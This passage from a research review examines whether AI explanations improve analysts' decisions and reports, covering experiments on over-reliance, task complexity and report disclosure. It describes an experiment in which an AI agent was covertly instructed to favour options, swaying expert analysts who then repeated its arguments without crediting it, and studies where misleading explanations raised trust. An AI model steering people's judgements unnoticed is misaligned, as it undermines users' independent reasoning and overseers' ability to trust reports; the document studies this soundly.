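The results do not support the claim, also made in Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues' abstract, that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone. Once the AI was gone, people who had seen wrong explanations were only two points less accurate than those who had seen only the answers. They scored about 11 points higher than on their first six pictures, compared with about 14 points higher for the other two groups with AI. All three groups did worse without the AI than with it, but people who had seen only its answers lost about as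 much accuracy as those who had seen wrong explanations.

So wrong explanations had a clearer effect on how people described the styles than on how they classified buildings. This could still be serious for analysts, because they have to write down their reasons and colleagues may reuse them. A fraud team could keep making good decisions for months while new reviewers learned a false rule from its case notes.

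Participants who saw correct explanations did not score higher on reasoning than those who saw only the answers. Participants could reopen an accurate description of each style at any time, so the explanations may have taught them little. The final test also came within minutes, and participants needed no knowledge of architecture. An experienced analyst might notice a wrong reason immediately, while a new analyst might remember it for much longer.

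### Knowledge that only the analyst has

Analysts often have information that the algorithm lacks. A fraud reviewer may have spoken to the customer, and an intelligence analyst may know that a source has lied before. Analysts who reason well give the algorithm more weight when its information is better than theirs and less when it is worse.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* offers one account of why people fail to do this. Its authors, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), hypothesise that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using a constant weight $w$:

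$$\text{final estimate}=w\times\text{algorithm's estimate}+(1-w)\times\text{own estimate}$$

Suppose a model estimates a 60% risk of fraud. A reviewer phones the customer, hears a convincing story and estimates the risk at 10%. If she gives the two estimates equal weight out of habit, her final estimate is 35%, even though the call may have settled the question. If an explanation makes the model seem more competent and raises its weight, $w$, to 0.7, her final estimate is 45%.

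Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning makes people use their own knowledge less. They asked 752 people online, well over half of whom had some hiring experience, to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula determined the right decision, and an extra point for fit counted more than an extra point for education or experience.

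The AI never had the rating for fit. Participants did not see it in the first 20 rounds. In the next 20 they saw it, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. A third of them saw no reasoning for the recommendation, a third saw brief reasoning and a third saw extensive reasoning.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
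|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with AI, without rating for fit (%) | 88.7 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Agreement with AI, with rating for fit (%) | 77.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| Gain in accuracy from the rating (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

When participants knew more than the AI, seeing its reasoning still raised their rate of agreement with it by about four points. The rating for fit also improved accuracy by two or three points less among those who saw the reasoning than among those who did not. Both differences were statistically significant.

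People who saw the reasoning still got more than four-fifths of the benefit of their extra knowledge, so "crowds out" is a strong description of this effect. Part of the difference may also come from the first 20 rounds. Chen, Gao and Liang say that the reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information, which left the groups that saw it less room to gain later. But this would not explain why those groups agreed with the AI more often once they had the extra rating.

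Participants read a language model's rewrite of the AI's original reasoning. The researchers asked the model for either one line of argument or three reasons that supported the final decision, and told it to keep expressions of indecision out of the brief version. Chen, Gao and Liang had suggested that an AI's reasoning might help people because it naturally contains inconsistencies and signs of doubt, but the rewriting probably removed many of these. The experiment is therefore better evidence about one-sided written rationales than about raw reasoning.

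The results may also differ for analysts. The researchers suggest that experts could trust their own knowledge more, or could be especially easily swayed by reasoning in their field's jargon. The rating for fit was unusually easy to use because it was a number on the same scale as the AI's information. A reviewer with a vague feeling that a customer sounded honest has to decide how much weight to give that feeling, and might discard it more easily.

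### Explanations that people avoid or fail to use

In most experiments the explanation appears automatically, but at work an analyst often has to click to see it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied whether people choose to look. According to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, 2,512 people recruited online acted as loan officers. They decided on pairs of real $10,000 loans from a private lender to unemployed borrowers. In each pair, an AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI or approve both loans.

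In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see explanations. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than those with a neutral bonus to look at the predictions and less likely to look at the explanations, particularly if they knew race and gender might come up. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they skipped explanations about ten percentage points more often than the neutral group. The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones.

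Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Explanations showing that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers made people more likely to override it, so someone who wanted the bonus had a reason not to know. A fraud reviewer with an hourly target for closing cases might also avoid an explanation that could oblige her to investigate further. This is a guess, because her reason would be lack of time rather than moral discomfort.

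Chan's second experiment left out fairness and tested whether people recognise when an explanation would help them use what they know. In the registered plan, *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), participants predict whether a borrower repaid a loan. The borrower has a two-year employment gap, and an AI has labelled them high-risk. Participants say how much they would pay for an explanation that names the main reason for the label. They then learn that the borrower spent the gap on an accredited training course, and say again how much they would pay.

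The new information should make the explanation more valuable. Suppose the gap is the main reason for half of such labels, and borrowers who spent the gap training default 20% of the time when it is the main reason and 80% of the time when it is not. Someone who knows about the course but not the reason for the label can only guess, because the chance of default is 50%. Someone who knows the reason but not about the course has no grounds to doubt the label, so she always predicts default and is also right half the time. Someone who knows both predicts repayment when the gap is the main reason and default when it is not, and is right 80% of the time.

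But the amount people would pay fell by 25.6% after they learned about the course. It rose, by 23.7%, only among people whom the researchers guided through the logic. Everyone stated a price first without the information and then with it, so some of the fall could reflect fading curiosity. Fading curiosity would not explain the rise among people who had guidance, although the guidance may have hinted that they should pay more.

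An explanation and a piece of outside knowledge may each be useless to an analyst without the other. A reviewer who knows that a parcel is a gift has good reason to doubt its score if the address mismatch drove it, but not if a stolen card did, so she needs to know which it was. Chan's results suggest that people may fail to see this connection even when they have the explanation, so training them to combine the two might help more than improving the explanation.

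### Explanations that challenge the first answer

Including arguments against the algorithm's answer can make explanations less one-sided. The detailed figures in *Evaluating the False Trust*, by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, support this approach less clearly than the paper's conclusion does. The researchers gave school leavers eight difficult science and maths problems with AI answers that were wrong half the time, and assigned 25 people to each condition. The percentages below for wrong answers are calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates.

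| | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Correct judgements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61 | 53 | 54 |
| AI's reasoning | 76 | 55 | 60 |
| Argument for the answer | 75 | 58 | 58 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 60 |

People who saw the AI's reasoning judged the answers as accurately as people who saw arguments on both sides, but they accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers. Two-sided arguments may therefore suit work in which accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, but the difference in wrong answers accepted comes from only about eight judgements.

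Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, generated explanations of how the AI's choice differed from the one a person would probably make. A fraud reviewer, for example, might see, "The addresses do not match, but this customer has sent gifts to the same place for years." In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's ability to decide on their own more than one-sided explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. This result is more hopeful than the one for architectural styles, because people learned something they could use without the AI. But the software has to predict what the person would choose, which is difficult when an analyst's view depends on a phone call that the software has no record of.

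## Whether explanations change what analysts write

An explanation could change an analyst's report without changing the analyst's decision. The most direct test would be to randomly vary whether analysts see an explanation beside the algorithm's output, then have raters score their reports.

A limited search of research on intelligence, threat and crime analysis found no experiment testing whether explanations change what analysts write, so the evidence on written reports is indirect. A chapter by van Gerwen and colleagues discusses a related subject, the challenges of explaining AI to threat-intelligence analysts.

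### Reports of illegal content

The closest experiment studied people who report illegal content to online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires these reports to explain why the content is illegal, so they resemble very short analytic assessments. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* compared reports that people wrote without AI, with conventional explainable AI, and with "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against an answer instead of recommending one. Two raters scored each report's depth of reasoning, coverage of the relevant elements, reasoning about proportionality and overall quality.

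These are the right things to score, but the experiment had no output-only condition, so it can't isolate the effect of the explanations. A difference between the two AI groups would also be hard to interpret, because evaluative AI adds opposing evidence and removes the recommendation.

Another indirect approach is to examine the explanations themselves, since analysts may paste them into their reports. *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (2026) compared analysts' explanations of how figures changed over time with machine-written ones. Both kinds were about equally readable. The analysts' explanations contradicted themselves least, those from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came fairly close, and those from the smaller GPT-4o-mini did worse. Yet in most direct comparisons, o3's explanations were at least as persuasive as the analysts'.

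An analyst who pasted in such text might therefore make a report slightly less coherent without making it less convincing. Both models are old, and newer ones may contradict themselves less. The comparison also does not cover analysts who read an explanation and then write in their own words.

### Fifty analysts and an agent that took sides

*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on working analysts. In it, 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent that writes and runs code. All had experience of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. They estimated how much an advisory programme had raised productivity at a fictional cooperative's farms, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

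The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible options. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, the researchers tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would favour. Without telling the analysts, they instructed the agent to argue honestly for that option and to drop it if the data clearly supported the other. None of the analysts guessed that the agent had these instructions. The table shows how often they chose the agent's option, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

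| Choice | Options | Chose the agent's option (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92 |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or count larger producers more | 90 |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time, or compare levels after adjusting for other differences | 82 |
| Farms covered | All members' farms, or only farms in the programme | 81 |

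On average, analysts chose the option their agent favoured about 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, express the same result as a difference of 72 points, since analysts chose an option about 14% of the time when their agent favoured the other. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. That is a flaw, but a difference this large is unlikely to depend on it.

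Analysts who took a side before the agent gave its own switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

The final recommendation depended less on the coin toss. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.069 for the main analysis. With about 25 analysts in each group, the margin of error on the 18-point difference is roughly 27 points, so the agent's last piece of advice may have had no effect or a large one.

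By then the agent had already influenced the numbers. The cooperative would expand the programme only if productivity rose by 3% to 4%, and the earlier choices affected whether the estimate reached that threshold. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme from the four earlier coin tosses alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

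When the agent took a side in the final recommendation, analysts were 23 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate (p = 0.110). This difference could easily be chance. If it is real, persuasive advice at the last step could lead to reports whose conclusions don't follow from their figures.

### How the analysts justified their choices

When the analysts explained their choices after the task, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Mediafax and Obozrevatel both report that 15% credited the AI with the arguments. But the paper's figure includes any mention of the agent, so the share who gave it credit may be lower.

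Some of the repetition may be coincidence. An analyst who measures yield per hectare will probably defend that choice with the usual arguments, whether or not an agent suggested them. Coincidence is much less likely to explain sentences that match almost word for word.

Leaving out the agent isn't necessarily dishonest either. The analysts had to give reasons for their choices, and a reason can be good even if it came from the agent. But their readers would not have known that a coin toss had decided which option the analyst defended for most of these choices.

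The analysts seem to have been largely unaware of this. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, yet 52% of those who answered the final questionnaire rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as those who credited it with the leading role. Analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

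A reasoning score might not reveal the agent's influence. Both options were defensible and the agent argued honestly, so an analyst could get a high score for a justification borrowed from the agent. If the coin had landed the other way, the same analyst might have got the same score for defending the opposite choice. The score would correctly measure how well the argument supported the choice, but not whether the analyst had compared the two options.

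A separate score for how well a report treats alternatives would be more informative. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and according to Cornelißen, in 39% of decisions the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Asking analysts for the best case against their choice would show whether they had learned anything beyond the agent's argument.

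### Advice with and without arguments

The experiment measures the combined effect of an agent's recommendation and its arguments. It can't separate the two because no group had an agent that recommended an option without giving reasons. If analysts had chosen such an agent's option 80% of the time, the arguments would have added six percentage points, compared with 31 points if they had chosen it 55% of the time.

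There are reasons to expect a large effect even without arguments. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one. Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or proposal one hears. The agent also did the coding, so accepting its option may have seemed like less work. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along".

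The screeners at MIT Solve offer a rough comparison. On average, GPT-4's written rationales added little to the effect of its verdicts, but they clearly added more when it rejected an entry on subjective grounds. The choices in Anthropic's experiment were also matters of judgement, so the agent's arguments could have had more effect than the rationales did on average at Solve.

A group given recommendations without arguments would also help researchers interpret what the analysts wrote, by showing how many analysts come up with the agent's usual arguments by themselves. If 50% did, compared with 77% of those who had heard the arguments, then hearing them would account for 27 percentage points of the repetition.

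The experiment also does not show how the agent affected the quality of the work. Eleven other analysts chose to work without it. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 analysts with the agent, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. But Mediafax reports that these 11 were less experienced on average, which could explain much of the gap.

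The researchers deliberately gave the agent strong preferences, so its influence in ordinary work may be weaker. But that influence would not disappear if nobody told the agent which side to take, because it chose the same five options in 91% of runs without such instructions.

### What access to AI does to reports

Two other studies examined reports or assessments by people doing analysts' work. Both tested access to AI, and neither tested explanations.

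In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue and colleagues (2025) studied financial analysts after the data company FactSet added generative AI to its platform in 2023. The analysts' reports drew on 40% more distinct sources, covered 34% more topics and used advanced analytical methods 25% more often, with no detected change in readability. But forecast errors rose by 59%, which would turn a typical error of ten cents a share into one of about 16 cents.

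Xue and colleagues suggest that the reports contained a more balanced mix of good and bad news, which was harder to combine into one forecast. If so, an analyst could follow the usual advice to consult more sources and consider both sides, yet make worse predictions, and a rater who rewarded breadth would not notice. The study was a natural experiment, based on a change the researchers did not control, so analysts who adopted the AI may have differed from others in ways that also affected their forecasts. However, the researchers checked other data vendors and did not find the same pattern.

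*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (2025), by Nitzl and colleagues, reports a more encouraging result. They gave 30 participants military intelligence tasks and let some use AI software that searched and summarised texts and picked out names of people, places and organisations. Under time pressure, the participants with AI produced clearly better assessments than the control group but were not more confident in them. In several experiments on explanations, by contrast, confidence rose and accuracy did not.

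The two studies are compatible because finding the relevant passage in many documents is a different task from forecasting a company's earnings, and a tool may help with the first and hinder the second. Nitzl and colleagues also saw limits to using AI when information is ambiguous or contradictory. Thirty people are too few for a precise estimate of how much the software helped.

An AI's suggestions may also make analysts less willing to write that they do not know. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say "I don't know". The researchers deliberately made the AI's suggestions wrong. People who saw them said "I don't know" far less often. Their confidence nearly doubled, but their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI. Payments for right answers and penalties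 for wrong ones only slightly reduced the effect.

Every suggestion was wrong, so the fall in accuracy is weak evidence of how ordinary AI tools affect accuracy. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more relevant to reports, because an intelligence analyst who cannot answer a question is supposed to say so. But these experiments tested suggestions, not explanations, and participants did not have to justify an assessment to a customer.

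### Comments on a draft

IARPA's REASON programme (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) aims to develop AI software that comments on analysts' draft reports. The comments are meant to point out relevant evidence the analyst has missed, and strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning. IARPA compares the software to a grammar checker, but for evidence and argument. The analyst still writes the report and decides which comments to accept.

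Such software might add this comment to the draft about the two watches: "The shared address could be a block of flats. Check this before concluding that the two people belong to the same gang." The comment would address the draft's main weakness.

Such a comment is the software's output, not an explanation of that output. If analysts wrote better reports with REASON, that would show that automated criticism can help, but not that explaining an algorithm's verdict helps. To test whether explanations help, researchers could give one group only the comment "The evidence does not support this inference" and another group the same comment with the reason about the block of flats.

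IARPA's announcement of the programme describes its goals but contains no test results. A convincing test would have all analysts revise their drafts for the same length of time but give only some of them the software's comments, because revision alone may improve a report. If the developers designed the comments around the same checklist that the raters use, analysts could raise their scores just by adding the items on it. Raters should therefore also judge whether the revised report answers the customer's question.

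### What a report should tell its reader

Readers usually take a signed report to be the analyst's own judgement. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic's researchers think a signature is becoming weaker evidence of independent judgement. Adding "The author used AI in preparing this report" would not help much, because it would be true whether the analyst used AI to correct the spelling or let it choose the method.

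Asking analysts how much they relied on AI has a different problem, which is that they may not know. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, makes this point about Anthropic's experiment. An analyst could sincerely write "The judgements in this report are entirely my own" and still mislead readers.

Analysts can more reliably report which choices the algorithm influenced and what would have happened with a different choice. Suppose an analyst of the farm programme writes this:

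> We measured productivity per hectare, as the AI agent recommended, and found that the programme raised it by 5%. If we measure productivity against operating costs instead, which is also defensible, the increase is 2%, too small to justify expanding the programme.

The reader now knows that the recommendation depends on one debatable choice, and can decide which measure matters more to the cooperative. This is useful even if the analyst has misjudged how much the agent influenced them. Before signing an analysis, Turner similarly wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how other choices might change the conclusion.

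A report should also separate what the analyst checked from what came only from the algorithm. A fraud reviewer might write, "The model gave this purchase a high score because of the address mismatch. I phoned the customer, who said it was a gift. I have not confirmed this with the recipient." A colleague who takes over the case can see what remains to be done. The US tradecraft standards already require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, and an algorithm is a method. A useful description would include how often the algorithm is wrong in similar cases and what information it lacks.

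It helps if analysts record their own view before they see the algorithm's. Cornelißen recommends a short note before the first prompt and a record of which alternatives the agent proposed and which the analyst examined. The note lets the analyst report that the assessment changed, and why. It may not stop the agent from changing the analyst's mind, since analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Software could save this record automatically, which would be more reliable than asking analysts to remember.

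The report should also name the model and version, because two analysts who used the same model are not fully independent sources. Suppose both used agents that favoured the same option, and each followed the agent 86% of the time. They would agree on 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 76% of such choices, against 50% if each had tossed a coin. If the choices were independent, they would agree on all four in about 33% of cases, against 6% for coin tosses. A reader who didn't know the analysts shared a model might mistake this agreement for corroboration. The risk is greatest when a third analyst builds on both reports and cannot open the underlying data.

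This record could fill several pages, and most senior readers want a short report. CETaS recommends keeping the assessment understandable to people without technical knowledge and making details of the system's performance and limits available on request. Most of the record can therefore go in an annex. But if replacing the algorithm's choice with another defensible one would reverse the recommendation, the analyst should say so beside the recommendation.

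## How the effect depends on the complexity of the task

An average effect near zero, like the 0.09 standard deviations in Haag's meta-analysis, can result from large effects that cancel out. If explanations raised accuracy by 0.3 standard deviations on complex tasks and lowered it by 0.3 on simple ones, the interaction effect would be 0.6, but an experiment with an even mix of the two would find an average effect of zero. A manager who read only the average might then remove explanations from complex tasks, where they help.

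### Why the difference is hard to measure

The statistician Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why few experiments can establish an interaction. Imagine that $N$ people take part. Half do simple tasks and half do complex ones, and half of each group see explanations. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their scores, the standard errors are

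$$\text{average effect: }\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}\qquad\text{interaction: }\frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

The interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect because it is a difference between two differences, each based on only half the participants. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. With 200 people, the average effect would have to be about 0.4 standard deviations, or the interaction about 0.8. The interaction of 0.6 in the example would fail to reach statistical significance in 44% of experiments of that size.

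Detecting an interaction half as large as the average effect takes 16 times the sample. The effect is half as large and its standard error is twice as large, so the ratio between them is four times smaller, and the required sample grows with the square of that factor. An experiment would need about 3,900 people to detect Haag's average of 0.09, and about 62,000 to detect an interaction half that size. The multiplier depends on the size of the interaction. Gelman pointed out in a 2023 post on the same rule that if a treatment works in one group and does nothing in the other, the interaction is twice the average effect, and the same sample is enough to detect both.

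Small experiments also exaggerate the interactions they find. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large, and when it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

Finding a significant effect on complex tasks but not on simple ones doesn't show that complexity matters, because the two effects may not differ significantly from each other. Researchers often conclude that complexity matters from such results, a shortcut that Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns against. For example, with 100 people doing each kind of task, an effect of 0.45 would be significant and an effect of 0.30 would not. But the difference between them is only 0.15, with a standard error of 0.28, so it could easily be due to chance.

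Complexity is in one way easier to study than experience, because the same analyst can do both simple and complex tasks. If analysts' scores on the two kinds of task correlate at 0.5, having each analyst do both kinds rather than one halves the standard error of the interaction between explanation and complexity.

### Complex tasks, algorithms and explanations

A task can be complex because it involves many pieces of information or because the links between them are uncertain. A fraud reviewer, for example, may have to read through 300 past purchases, or may have only two facts that point in opposite directions.

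A task can be simple even when the algorithm is complex. In the experiment by Hepenstal and colleagues, even the most elaborate searches could answer a simple question. A simple rule, such as "flag every purchase over $5,000", can still leave the reviewer with a very hard decision.

Explanations also vary in complexity, which Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured in *Explainable agency* by counting the causes an explanation includes. They worked with Consensus, a system that uses formal logic to detect events such as illegal fishing. Its raw proofs are too complicated for most intelligence operators, so the researchers wrote rules that remove one type of information at a time. They asked 123 lay people and five industry experts to rate the resulting explanations for maritime patrol and weather prediction. People generally preferred fuller explanations, as long as these left out the low-level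 logical steps. The experts did not need the explanations to include background knowledge. But the ratings measure satisfaction, and people may like an explanation that does not improve their judgement.

### Cheaper checking or a fuller load

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an algorithm against what they stand to gain from it. For example, a reviewer might be willing to spend up to a minute checking a score. On a simple purchase, she needs 30 seconds without an explanation and 20 seconds with one, so she checks either way. On a complex purchase, she needs five minutes without an explanation and 40 seconds with one, so she checks only if she has the explanation. By this argument, explanations reduce over-reliance most on complex tasks. However, if the explanation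 for the complex purchase takes four minutes to work through, she will accept the score with or without it.

The opposing argument is that a complex task leaves an analyst little spare attention, and reading an explanation uses some of it. An overloaded analyst may stop checking the output and assume it is sound because it comes with an explanation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that complexity increases information overload and that experiments often ignore it. Lane and Boussioux linked screeners' reliance on written rationales to high cognitive load.

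*When AI Persuades* (2026) provides some evidence for the overload argument. In this experiment, people trusted explanations designed to mislead much more on hard tasks than on easy ones. On hard tasks, they trusted the misleading explanations more than honest ones. But the experiment measured this effect in ratings of trust, which do not always match what people decide.

Under both arguments, people who see only an algorithm's output will defer to it more when the task is hard, but the arguments differ on what an explanation adds in that case.

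### Mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test the argument about the effort of checking. Participants recruited online had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Half saw only the suggestion. The others also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could spot the mistake.

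In the first experiment, 170 people did a mix of easy and medium mazes and another 170 did only hard ones. The table shows how much the highlighted path reduced over-reliance. The numbers are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, where zero means no effect.

| Maze | Reduction in over-reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
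| Hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

The path clearly reduced over-reliance only in the hard mazes, where it also raised accuracy in an exploratory analysis. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations help when a task is hard enough to make them worth using. Their estimates rise in the order they predicted, but they tested the effect at each maze size separately, which is the shortcut Data Colada warns against. The effects in the hard and easy mazes differ by about 1.6, with a range of −0.6 to 3.7 based on a rough calculation from the published intervals. The easy mazes also probably left little over-reliance to reduce, since all six testers had solved them unaided.

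The benefit in hard mazes is better supported. It appeared again in a later experiment by the same team, with 114 people and only hard mazes (2.47, 95% interval 1.72 to 3.36). In that experiment, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent, as expected if they weigh effort against gain.

The best evidence for the argument comes from changing the explanation while keeping the mazes the same. Another 170 people received the path as written directions, such as "left, left, up". In both medium and hard mazes, they followed wrong suggestions more often than people who saw the path highlighted. An exploratory analysis found no difference between people given written directions and people given no explanation. Both explanations contained the same information, but it no longer helped when people had to trace the path through the maze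 themselves.

Making mistakes more obvious helped further. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. This approach is unrealistic for most systems, because software that can detect its own mistakes could correct them instead.

People also seemed to recognize when explanations were useful. In the last experiment, 76 people chose whether to do a maze with an explanation or earn more credits by doing it without one. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

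*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports on 264 people who looked for the shortest path and 210 who corrected short texts. They received a suggested answer with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance, and full ones reduced it more. This supports the idea that people use explanations they can check, though it does not directly replicate the maze experiments.

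A highlighted path through a maze proves that the answer is right if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Analysts rarely get explanations this conclusive. A feature attribution, for example, cannot prove that an answer is right. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos says that developers have few kinds of explanation that are much easier to verify than the task is to do.

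### Ambiguous biographies

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found almost the opposite pattern. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an algorithm's suggestion, and 97 of them also saw the words that had most influenced it, highlighted by LIME.

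A hard biography took no more searching than an easy one, but it was less clear which profession it described. To measure this, the researchers had participants judge some biographies without the algorithm and noted the share, $a$, who chose the most popular answer. They defined difficulty as

$$d=1-\frac{a-0.2}{0.8}$$

A biography's difficulty is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. It is 0.5 if 60% choose the most popular answer. The analysis used 14 biographies that the algorithm had got wrong, with difficulties from 0.10 to 0.66.

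People followed more wrong suggestions on harder biographies, with or without highlights. On easy biographies, the highlights reduced over-reliance. This benefit shrank as the biographies became more ambiguous, and on the hardest ones, people with highlights followed wrong suggestions slightly more often than people without them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the interaction and found it significant for over-reliance (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). The over-reliance result is weaker than it looks because their statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not between biographies. With only 14 biographies, one or two unusual ones could produce the pattern.

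Still, Zhang and colleagues' explanation is plausible. A reader who can tell that a biography describes a surgeon will notice that the highlighted words are a poor reason to call her a professor. If the reader can't tell, they have nothing to check the highlighted words against, so the words serve only as evidence for the algorithm's answer.

This would also reconcile the results from the biographies with those from the mazes. A large maze is hard because there is a lot to search, but it has one answer that anyone can verify. An ambiguous biography takes seconds to read, but more effort won't make it clearer. An analyst looking for one payment among 10,000 faces a problem like the maze. Deciding whether that payment was a bribe is more like classifying the biography.

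### More elaborate explanations

The complexity of the explanation can also vary while the task stays the same. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) asked 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then judged ten images with each of four versions of an AI system that had been 81% accurate in testing. Each version showed more information than the one before.

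*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports how demanding and stressful the clinicians found each version. The two papers give identical participant ages and average trust ratings, so they appear to describe the same experiment and do not count as independent evidence. The table combines their estimates. Agreement, mental demand and stress are ratings on five-point scales.

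| What the AI showed | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with AI | Mental demand | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 73.6 | 3.22 | 1.71 | 1.07 |
| Diagnosis and probabilities | 74.1 | 3.17 | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| The same, with the tumour's location | 66.3 | 3.26 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| The same, with areas of high and low confidence | 66.8 | 3.08 | 1.61 | 1.29 |

The first two rows are output-only conditions, because probabilities don't explain the diagnosis. Accuracy was about seven points lower with the two versions that marked the tumour's location than with the diagnosis alone (p = 0.005 and p = 0.009). With the most elaborate version, clinicians also took over 50% longer and found the AI's suggestions harder to understand. Clinicians still did better with every version than without AI.

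The other ratings do not fit well with overload, the explanation these results suggest. If overloaded clinicians had deferred to the AI, their agreement with it should have risen, but it barely changed when the AI marked the tumour's location and fell with the most elaborate version. Mental demand did not rise significantly either. Rezaeian and colleagues say in their discussion that the most elaborate version increased mental demand, but their own estimate of mental demand is slightly lower for that version than for the diagnosis alone. Stress did rise when the AI first marked the location (p = 0.015), though one significant result in six comparisons is weak evidence.

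Accuracy may have dropped because all the clinicians saw the elaborate versions last, when they may have been tired. Each version had ten images, so a drop of seven points is less than one image per clinician. A single harder image or one extra mistake by the AI could have caused it.

Senoner and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning radiologists to heatmaps, and the heatmaps improved accuracy. The tasks also differ, since marking a spot on a chest X-ray helps a doctor decide whether a lesion is there, but marking a breast tumour does less to show whether it is malignant.

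Showing a single probability may make people more careful with difficult cases than an elaborate explanation does. When the AI's diagnosis came with a probability below 90%, clinicians agreed with it less and took about 50% longer than they had without any probabilities. However, their accuracy did not measurably improve, and the fixed order of the versions also weakens this comparison.

### What kind of analysis the task requires

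In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) sorted 37 studies by task to try to explain why experiments on explanations contradict one another. They distinguished three types of analysis. The examples in the table are from analysts' work.

| Type | Time | Data | Uncertainty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Present or past | Nearly complete | Low | Check whether a transfer broke a reporting rule |
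| Inferential | Present or past | Incomplete | High | Work out who owned an unidentified phone |
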